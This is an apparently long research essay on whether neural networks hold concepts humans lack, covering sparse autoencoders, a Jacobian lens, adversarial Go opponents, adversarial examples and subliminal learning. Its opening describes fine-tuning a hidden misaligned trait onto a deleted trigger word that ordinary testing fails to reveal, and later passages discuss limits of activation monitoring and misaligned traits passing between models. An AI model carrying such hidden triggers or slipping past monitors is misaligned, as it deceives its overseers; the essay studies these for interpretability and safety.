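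Their pilot experiments also suggest that many new words act more like instructions than names. When they trained words only through requests such as "Give me a ~ answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had, the words failed as names in 11 of 12 cases, meaning that the two small models could not reliably use them to recognise the concept or compare answers. Training on direct questions, such as whether a passage contains the new word's trait, fixed this problem in almost every run.

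Africa and Holmes fine-tuned each model on harmful examples with the new word as the whole system prompt, the text that sets a model's behaviour, so that the model would tie the trait to the word. Then they deleted the word. In the sports experiment, when they trained Qwen with an ordinary English label instead, typing that label and close variants later made 32 per cent of its answers misaligned. When they used the new word and then deleted it, the same prompts made only 0.1 per cent misaligned. None of about 1,040 typed prompts, including the model's own synonyms, brought the network close to the state the word produced, but the trait returned when the word was restored. A tester who typed only ordinary requests could easily conclude that the trait was gone.

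In that sense, existing words fell short of triggering the behaviour, although "reckless sports advice" describes it well. The separation also came largely from the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the word's effect on Gemma and OLMo was close to that of ordinary text. Even afterwards, an automated search with access to the weights found strange strings that partly restored the trait in those two models.

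### Describing a concept nobody supplied

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, came closer to discovery by not specifying in advance what their method should find. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers, and another copy of the model comes to prefer cats after training on those lists. A person reading the lists would see nothing about cats.

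The SALVE method keeps the model frozen and trains 128 embeddings to stand in for its system prompt, so that the model predicts the numbers as well as possible. SALVE then asks the model to state its system prompt. The replies are often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the sentences that best help the model predict the numbers. In five runs for each of four animals, 18 of the 20 resulting prompts named the right animal. Seven other methods, which searched for a prompt without training embeddings and asking the model about them, never named the right animal.

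SALVE improves on plug-in evaluation because it scores a description by how well the description predicts the data, so researchers don't need to choose an effect to measure. But the hidden concept was a human one that the researchers had planted. The recovered prompts also predicted the numbers less well than the original prompt, closing about 76 per cent of the gap between an empty prompt and the original. Since the original was in plain English, the search missed a better description that existed in human language. If SALVE failed to describe an unknown concept, that concept might therefore still be expressible in human language.

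A new word could also stand for something that researchers find inside a model, such as a steering vector, a direction they add to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The LessWrong post *We're Talking Past Our Models* describes a vector that made a model's answers more evil. When asked about the vector while it was active, the model gave slightly incoherent replies. The post suggests instead teaching the model a word for the vector, so that the model's answers can confirm what the vector means. People had again chosen the concept, but the same approach could be tried on directions that start without a name, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

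## Unsupervised feature searches in language and biology models

Nearly all the new words in those experiments stood for concepts that researchers had picked beforehand. With a sparse autoencoder, the tool Poupart tried on Leela Chess Zero, researchers find features first and look for names afterwards. They train it on a language model's activations from a large body of text, without specifying any features.

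The model's neurons, the units that each output a single number, are hard to interpret individually because many respond to things that look unrelated. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once, and a single neuron would then carry a mixture of features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons could also carry mixtures if the features were at right angles to one another but did not line up with the neurons.

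### How the autoencoder finds features

The best-known example is by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and gives each feature i a strength fᵢ, which is zero or positive. The second half, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ for each feature. It rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant b:

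x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features for each activation.

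Suppose a layer has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Let b be zero and λ be 0.1. The first two features rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, for a loss of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. The third feature alone also rebuilds it exactly, with strength 2 and a loss of 0.20. Lowering that strength to 1.95 reduces the loss to 0.1975, because the penalty falls by 0.005 and the squared error rises by only 0.0025. The loss is therefore lowest when the autoencoder uses only the third feature, at slightly less than the strength needed to rebuild the activation exactly.

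Suppose the first feature fires on French text, the second on text about food and the third on restaurant menus. The autoencoder will use the menu feature. If the network had stored "French" and "food" separately, that description would be wrong, even though the rebuilt activation is almost perfect. The search can find things nobody thought of because the loss doesn't include any human concepts, but the loss also doesn't measure how the network uses the information.

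Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the features accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest.

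That leaves up to 35 per cent of the variance unreconstructed. Some of it may be noise. Some may be concepts too rare for the autoencoder to have learned a feature for them, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger autoencoders and describe their list of features as incomplete. Some may be information that the network doesn't store as a sum of a few directions. A concept that only the machine has could be in either of the last two groups, but a larger autoencoder would help find only the rare concepts.

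### Naming the features

At this stage a feature has a number but no description. Number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder became the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature because people looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and saw that they all mentioned the bridge. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so another language model usually does it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The model receives some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and proposes a concept that the first group shares. A model then marks whether other texts contain that concept, and researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's actual activations.

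The search can therefore find features without human concepts, but naming them requires such concepts. This matters most for the features that score badly. A low score may mean that the feature is an accident of training, that the describing model missed something, or that the feature stands for a real pattern with no short description, and the score alone doesn't show which. In a discussion under the LessWrong essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author accepts that a network might work mostly with features stored as directions, yet those features might be very hard to understand. Most of the field's methods assume that features stored this way can also be understood.

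Good scores can mislead too, because they mostly come from texts on which the feature fires. A feature that fires only on requests to build bombs might be labeled "harmful requests" and score well, even though it never fires on requests to make poison. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such gaps in an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature.

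Of 1,347 features whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts did not explain this. Human judges who didn't know which texts were which compared 62 of the failures with the originals and called 79 per cent indistinguishable. They said the same of 83 per cent of the texts that had activated the feature.

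The modest failure rate of about 6 per cent applies to a favourable sample. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, after removing those that were too rare or that stopped firing when their examples were shortened. Wider autoencoders, the obvious way to list more features and catch rare concepts, also did worse on average.

When a feature fires on only one of two texts that people can't tell apart, the network might be drawing a distinction that people lack. A more ordinary explanation is that the difference comes from the autoencoder, not from the network's concepts. An autoencoder with one feature for mathematics and another for algebra can reduce its penalty for active features by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on, much as the menu feature replaced two others above.

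For most features in the same experiment, a language model could continue the feature's pattern from examples alone. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the prompt in early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. The AlphaZero researchers also relied on examples when they taught concepts through prototypes. Examples may therefore offer a way to work with features that nobody can name.

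### Features that resist description

A feature may also be hard to describe because people look at which texts activate it instead of what it changes in the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied these changes by calculating, from the model's weights, which tokens each feature makes more likely. They counted a feature as semantic if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens and its top ten tokens were spelled alike and had similar embeddings. One such feature makes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" more likely.

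Averaged across layers, about 24 per cent of the features for Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent for Gemma-2-9B passed. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer. The test is also narrow. A feature for sarcasm would probably fail it, because no set of similarly spelled words means sarcasm. In Llama-3.1-8B, hardly any features in the early layers passed, but many features in those layers recognised particular input tokens instead of promoting output tokens.

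The features that passed do affect the model. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, switching one off changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature that had failed. The features that failed may serve other functions. For example, a feature can change which earlier words the next layer attends to without being tied to any recognisable token. An engineer could describe that function, but would not find it by asking what the text is about. Much of what looks nameless may therefore be part of the model's internal processing rather than an unfamiliar concept about the world.

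Descriptions can also fail when people try to use them. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's main experiments with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but the results depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also struggled to distinguish features on similar themes. As the title suggests, a label such as "coffee" can look right on the best examples and be wrong elsewhere. Claude's own autoencoders, which they could not access, may be better. They sensibly require that a feature respond reliably to the concept and that changing the feature change the concept's role in the output. A description based only on activating texts addresses only the first requirement.

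### Finding unknown concepts and testing known ones

By 2025 many researchers had lost patience with sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues review the most damaging results. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers using an autoencoder's features did no better than those using the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than the autoencoder did. Plain prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders a lower priority in response.

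Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tests the concept was an input, because somebody had already decided to look for, say, basketball players. An autoencoder is bound to do poorly at this, because its features contain less information than the activation they were built to reproduce. But a probe cannot list concepts that nobody has labelled, and they argue that autoencoders do well when the concept is the output, meaning that the search has to find it. Movva and colleagues used autoencoders to find concepts that predict clicks on news headlines and the party of a speaker in Congress. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to find which concepts a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem.

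The distinction explains the pattern of results well, though part of the autoencoder's advantage is that the simpler methods don't compete at this task. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who already knows what surprise is could discover that it predicts clicks. These successes are therefore evidence that autoencoders can find unexpected uses of human concepts, but they provide little evidence about concepts that humans lack.

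*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports a similar case in an image model. Researchers had spent years cataloguing neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. An autoencoder found features that the neuron-by-neuron search had missed, and showed that some apparently unreadable neurons contributed to readable features. The features were new to the catalogue, but curve detectors were already familiar.

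### A lens that reads activations as words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of search, which is not open-ended but gives a readable result. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it does.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, works on the residual stream, the running activation that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the activation would change the model's final layer, at the same point in the text and at all later points. They averaged this over a thousand prompts, which gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J and applies the model's ordinary output step:

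scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the part of the model that turns its final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging over many prompts helps the lens show a model's intermediate steps. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, introduces the lens with the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A model has to get from webs to a spider before it can answer "eight". In that prompt, more "spider" in the activation makes "eight" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated prompts, such effects mostly cancel, leaving the activation's tendency to make the model say "spider". The lens can therefore show "spider", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

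Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, typically up to 25. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in an activation, yet it has a large effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category and name it. The researchers split their vector for each concept into a J-space part, which held 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

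If 7 per cent of a vector's variance can carry nearly everything the model can report about a concept, the 35 per cent that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct in Claude 3 Sonnet could contain a great deal of information.

### What a readout in words can miss

The clearest gap appears when a model uses information without having it ready to report. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have been tracking their length, but the lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout and Claude answered 46. Altering the numbers in the J-space changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

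In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently also stored the language in some other form, which it used for routine tasks such as continuing the text.

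The lens misses ordinary human concepts, such as line width and Spanish, as well as exotic ones. Machine concepts pose a further difficulty because every direction in the lens belongs to a token, so a concept without its own token can appear only indirectly, as a scatter of related words. Even "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, appears as "prompt" and "injection". The lens doesn't show how its words relate to each other, so a person has to notice that these two belong together. At some points in the text, Gurnee and colleagues can't make sense of the top words. They can't tell whether these words are noise, concepts without a name, or something meaningful that the researchers fail to recognise.

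*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, incidentally shows how much the lens's results depend on the model's vocabulary. The reviewer's team reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. On crossword clues, lines of verse and other ambiguous text, the lens showed four tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" or "this sentence". When the team pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model got worse at working out what kind of text it was reading.

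The reviewer calls this preliminary and suspects that English-language models do something similar, which the lens cannot show because these models have no single token for it. If so, whether people can see a step in a model's reasoning depends partly on how its designers happened to split text into tokens. A concept missing from one readout also isn't necessarily beyond human language, since the Chinese phrases translate easily.

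The reviewer recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A reader who tested it on a small Qwen model reported in the comments that it detected a hidden behaviour with a score of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that just counts words. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. Gurnee and colleagues do not think that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch every harmful plan, partly because well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

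They found that autoencoder features not aligned with the J-space mostly track grammar and other bookkeeping. This offers some reassurance about the rest of the activation, but it covers only the features that the autoencoder found and somebody managed to describe.

### The claim that neurons are already readable

All of this assumes that researchers need a second tool to make sense of the network. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly don't. He had helped find the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 and now thinks the field misread it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, the neuron that responds to cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have.

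Cammarata blames the unreadable later layers of InceptionV1 on flaws in its design. With ordinary improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output separately, found that about 90 per cent of these sides had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model, by the project's most generous measure.

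Cammarata warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job, which is the main difficulty with them. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization. Somebody who has traced the neuron's history can understand it, but no person would have put those three things in one category beforehand. The V-shape neuron similarly looked incoherent because people were sorting its images by object, and it made sense once somebody found the right description.

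This is some of the best evidence that "unexplained" often means "not yet explained", but it doesn't show that people understand the network. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford says the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the top models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because people can know what each part responds to without knowing what millions of them compute together.

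In a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of a Qwen model on each token, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, applied the same limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But because the largest model has many more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many on each token as the smallest. Following one prediction through the largest model would therefore mean examining far more neurons, however clear each one was.

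The essay may also conflict less with the autoencoder work than it seems to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where many layers share limited room, but not among the neurons inside each layer, where it would create too much interference. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, while Cammarata's figures are for neurons. If Linsefors is right, an autoencoder is necessary for searching the residual stream but not the neurons.

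### The charge of reification

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) make a more basic objection in *Reify This*. They accuse interpretability researchers of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing, and draw a parallel with the early history of IQ. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman used factor analysis to reduce many test scores to one number, then took that number for a real quantity in the mind called intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that factor analysis always returns something, and Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on data as unrelated as oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews.

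A sparse autoencoder has the same weakness. It will return a list of features for any activations, and a language model will generate a name for nearly any set of texts. The menu feature in the toy example fitted the data perfectly but could still have been an artifact of the autoencoder. People who read about "the deception feature" can easily forget that its name began as a guess.

The parallel breaks down because researchers can intervene on a network, whereas Spearman could not lower a person's intelligence and watch the test scores change. Liu and Deng switched off a feature and measured the effect, and Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another and predicted the new answer. Such results are hard to explain if the directions are mere artefacts. They still don't establish that a feature is a unit the network itself uses, because changing a mixture of two real concepts would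 have effects too. They also don't show that the feature's name is right. Ronge and colleagues found that steering was fragile, which is what one would expect if many names were only approximately right. So the charge holds against features that researchers have named but never tested, which at this scale must be most of them.

### Biology models

In biology, researchers can also check a candidate concept against evidence from outside the network. If a feature of a protein model seems to mark where a protein binds a metal, a laboratory can test whether the protein binds the metal there. Researchers have therefore begun to train autoencoders on models of proteins and DNA, which learn from biological sequences much as language models learn from text.

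Simon and Zou's *InterPLM* applied the method to ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and compared each feature with the annotations in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known concepts such as binding sites and structural motifs, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the layer's neurons matched any concept, and they covered 15.

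Other features fired on consistent patterns that matched no annotation. These are the most likely places to find something new, but a missing annotation is weak evidence of novelty because databases are incomplete. Simon and Zou found that when a feature for a known motif fired on a protein without the matching label, the protein sometimes did contain the motif, which other database records could confirm. This check is useful to biologists and independent of the model, but it only confirms new instances of known concepts, so the unmatched features would need their own experiments.

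Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, gave similar results. Brixi and colleagues, working with Goodfire, found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins attach, and for elements of protein structure. One feature marked prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. It also fired on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR defence systems. The model had learned a fair amount of biology from unlabelled DNA sequences. Experts already knew all of these concepts, and the check could not have confirmed any others because it compared the features with existing genome annotations.

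Goodfire's 2026 report on Alzheimer's disease comes closest to a discovery. The company studied Prima Mente's model Pleiades, which can help to detect the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which researchers had not previously reported as a marker for Alzheimer's. Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier around fragment length, and it still worked on a separate group of patients. This is better evidence than a plausible name for a feature, because the finding no longer depends on the model or on anyone's interpretation of its activations. The result is still statistical, and it doesn't explain why the lengths differ or show whether a test based on them would help patients.

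Any laboratory can also measure fragment length, and cancer researchers were already using it. As with surprise and headlines, only the connection between the concept and the outcome was new. People could check the finding because they could state it in terms they already had. To check an unmatched feature in ESM-2, a biologist would first have to look at the proteins that activate it and guess what to measure.

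## Failures found before anyone had a concept for them

Every game of Go ends with a score, so nobody has to guess what to measure. An opponent that exploits a program's weakness will win even if nobody can describe that weakness.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues found such a weakness in KataGo, the program others had used to re-examine move 37 (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

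### An opponent trained only to win

The opponent learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run the network on any position, but they did not need its weights. They started the opponent from random settings and had it play weak early versions of KataGo first. They gave it no hint about what kind of weakness to look for.

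The opponent first exploited a loophole in how Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and the opponent got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules in its settings. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9 per cent of these games. The researchers then let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer change the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

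The researchers trained a new opponent against the patched version, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around one of the opponent's groups, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

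Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits (passes of the search) per move, it plays well above the best humans, but it still lost 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games. Even at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the unpatched KataGo lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs, so it can't be winning by playing good Go.

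Many professionals and amateurs had practised with KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness. They wrote several simple attacks by hand, and none worked well against the patched version. The ring weakness showed up in the score only after their search for losses had used about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's training.

### What people learned from the games

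People could describe the weakness once they had seen the games. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the opponent's game records and learned to use the ring strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server in more than 90 per cent of games, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

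Other players understood the strategy well enough to adapt it, and have since used it against several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The trained opponent itself won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, probably because it planned for KataGo's replies and these programs replied differently.

Once the researchers knew about rings, they also knew what to look for inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in the ring. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, while the layer before it showed no such difference. This named-concept check depended on knowing about rings, so nobody could have designed it before the losses.

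The ring is a concept that people have and the machine lacks, so it would belong to H−M in Kim's diagram. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, write that the best Go programs fail to represent this shape, although amateurs learn it easily. The non-human part is whatever KataGo uses instead to judge whether a group is safe. It works in nearly every normal game but fails on rings. Nobody has yet stated what it is, so people can say when KataGo will fail but can only partly explain why.

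### Defences up to 2024

In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used just 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues also trained opponents to beat later versions of KataGo. They then built their own defended version through nine rounds in which an opponent learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend.

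| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Wins for a newly trained opponent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97 |
| May 2023, some training on rings | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023, more training on rings | 4,096 | 65 |
| May 2024, positions from later attacks added | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the amount of search differs and different opponents produced the last two results. Still, every defended version lost a large share of its games to an opponent trained with much less compute. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design borrowed from image recognition, with a transformer. The new program reached professional strength but also lost to ring attacks, so the type of network is not the cause. They suspect the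 cause is self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions in which its way of judging groups fails.

People find the later rings similar to the first and no harder to defend against, but learning to handle one kind did not prepare KataGo well for the next. Having a concept for the failure let people explain and exploit it, but as of mid-2024 it had not let them fix it.

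The score also exposed a failure unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues trained an opponent from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring strategy, and this opponent beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits per move. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture.

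### Training on labels that look wrong

Anyone who looks at the board can see how KataGo lost its ring of stones. When an image classifier mislabels an adversarial example, an image slightly altered to fool it, people can see that the answer is wrong but not what in the image caused the error. Many researchers had treated such failures as flaws in the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these small changes affect patterns that people can't perceive but that do predict what an image shows.

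They use "feature" more broadly than the work on autoencoders does, to mean any function that assigns a number to an image. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the most damaging small change allowed. Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, another is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and a small change to the image can shift either by up to 0.1. For a cat, the first feature can fall only to 0.9, which still indicates a cat, but the second can fall to −0.05, which indicates a dog. Both separate cats from dogs perfectly on unaltered images, so ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them.

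Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, to test whether real images contain useful but fragile features. They trained an ordinary classifier, then altered each training picture very slightly until the classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, these look like normal pictures with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "frog". The team then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

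When they chose each wrong class at random, the new classifier got 63.3 per cent of the normal pictures right. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and training on normal pictures gave 95.3 per cent. In a stricter version, they chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so all dogs, for example, were labelled as frogs. A classifier that had learned what people see in those pictures would call a normal dog a frog. The new classifier still got 43.7 per cent of the normal pictures right.

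This resembles the teachability test for AlphaZero's concepts, because one network passed something on to another, which then became better at a real task. The patterns are therefore good candidates for machine concepts under Schut and colleagues' definition, although the experiment transferred them together without isolating any one of them.

### Features or bugs

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no features that help a network classify normal pictures. Nakkiran altered pictures so that they fooled one network while ten others still gave the correct answer. A newly trained network was fooled by 0.8 per cent of these pictures, compared with 52.1 per cent of pictures altered in the usual way. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new classifier got 2.5 per cent of normal pictures right. With the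 usual alterations, it got 23.7 or 33.2 per cent right, depending on how Nakkiran measured the size of a change.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed all adversarial examples were features. Fixing the bugs would still leave the examples that depend on useful patterns. They also accepted Gabriel Goh's point that a small alteration can add a faint trace of a pattern people recognise. Such traces could have inflated the random-label result, but they can't explain the fixed-rule result, where recognisable patterns point to the wrong class.

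Later critics questioned how real the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) traces at least some of the examples to interference between features in superposition. This interference is small on natural images, but *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that an attacker can activate combinations of features that never occur naturally. The alterations would then look like noise because they nudge many unrelated features, all of which might be familiar. Interference is a plausible cause of many failures, but it doesn't obviously explain why a second network can learn from the altered pictures.

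The best current evidence is that both kinds exist. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the original experiment and got 62.0 per cent with random labels and 33.4 per cent with the fixed rule. They then checked whether alterations that fooled one network also affected four others, trained in the same way from different random starts. With the smallest alterations they tried, 64 per cent of the successful ones hardly affected the other networks, so these mostly relied on quirks of a single network. When the alterations could be eight times as large, that share was 0.2 per cent, so nearly all the successful ones changed something the networks had learned in common.

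### The cause of a failure and its visible outcome

Seven years after the original experiment, people still can't describe these patterns beyond saying that they tend to lie in an image's fine detail. But anyone can see that a classifier has called a dog a frog. People can detect a failure if they recognize its outcome, even when they have no concept for its cause. In the harmless case of the word "lack", counting sentences showed the word's effect before anyone could explain it.

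A test has to provoke a failure to reveal it, though, and a standard test can even favour the system more likely to fail. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary medical classifiers with ones trained to resist small alterations. On tissue images, the ordinary classifier scored 88.6 per cent on the standard test and the resistant one 76.1 per cent. On versions of the images with blur, noise and similar flaws, the ordinary classifier scored 24.9 per cent and the resistant one 45.8 per cent.

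Some of these failures may occur even with good images and no attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared two classifiers on 50,000 unaltered photographs and found that the ordinary one was wrong and the attack-resistant one right on 4.3 per cent of them. Removing fine detail from those photographs corrected 32 per cent of the errors. Both figures probably overstate the problem, because any two networks disagree about some images, and altering images that a classifier already gets wrong can correct errors but cannot add any. When the researchers moved the fine detail to another photograph, it produced the same wrong answer in only 0.17 per cent of cases. Whatever misled the classifier therefore depended on the rest of the picture, so it is a poor candidate for a concept that could be taught separately.

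### A trait that people cannot see in the data

Researchers could use the score and the label to measure failure before they knew what they would find. They have no such measure for subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait, such as a love of cats, from lists of numbers generated by a "teacher" model. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They had removed everything but numbers from the teacher's output, yet the student still named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Hu and colleagues note that more worrying traits, including misaligned behaviour, can also pass from model to model.

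Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student were made from the same base model. Their explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's output moves its weights towards the other's, whatever the output is about. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition on small open models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. For each pair of models, they counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

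| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
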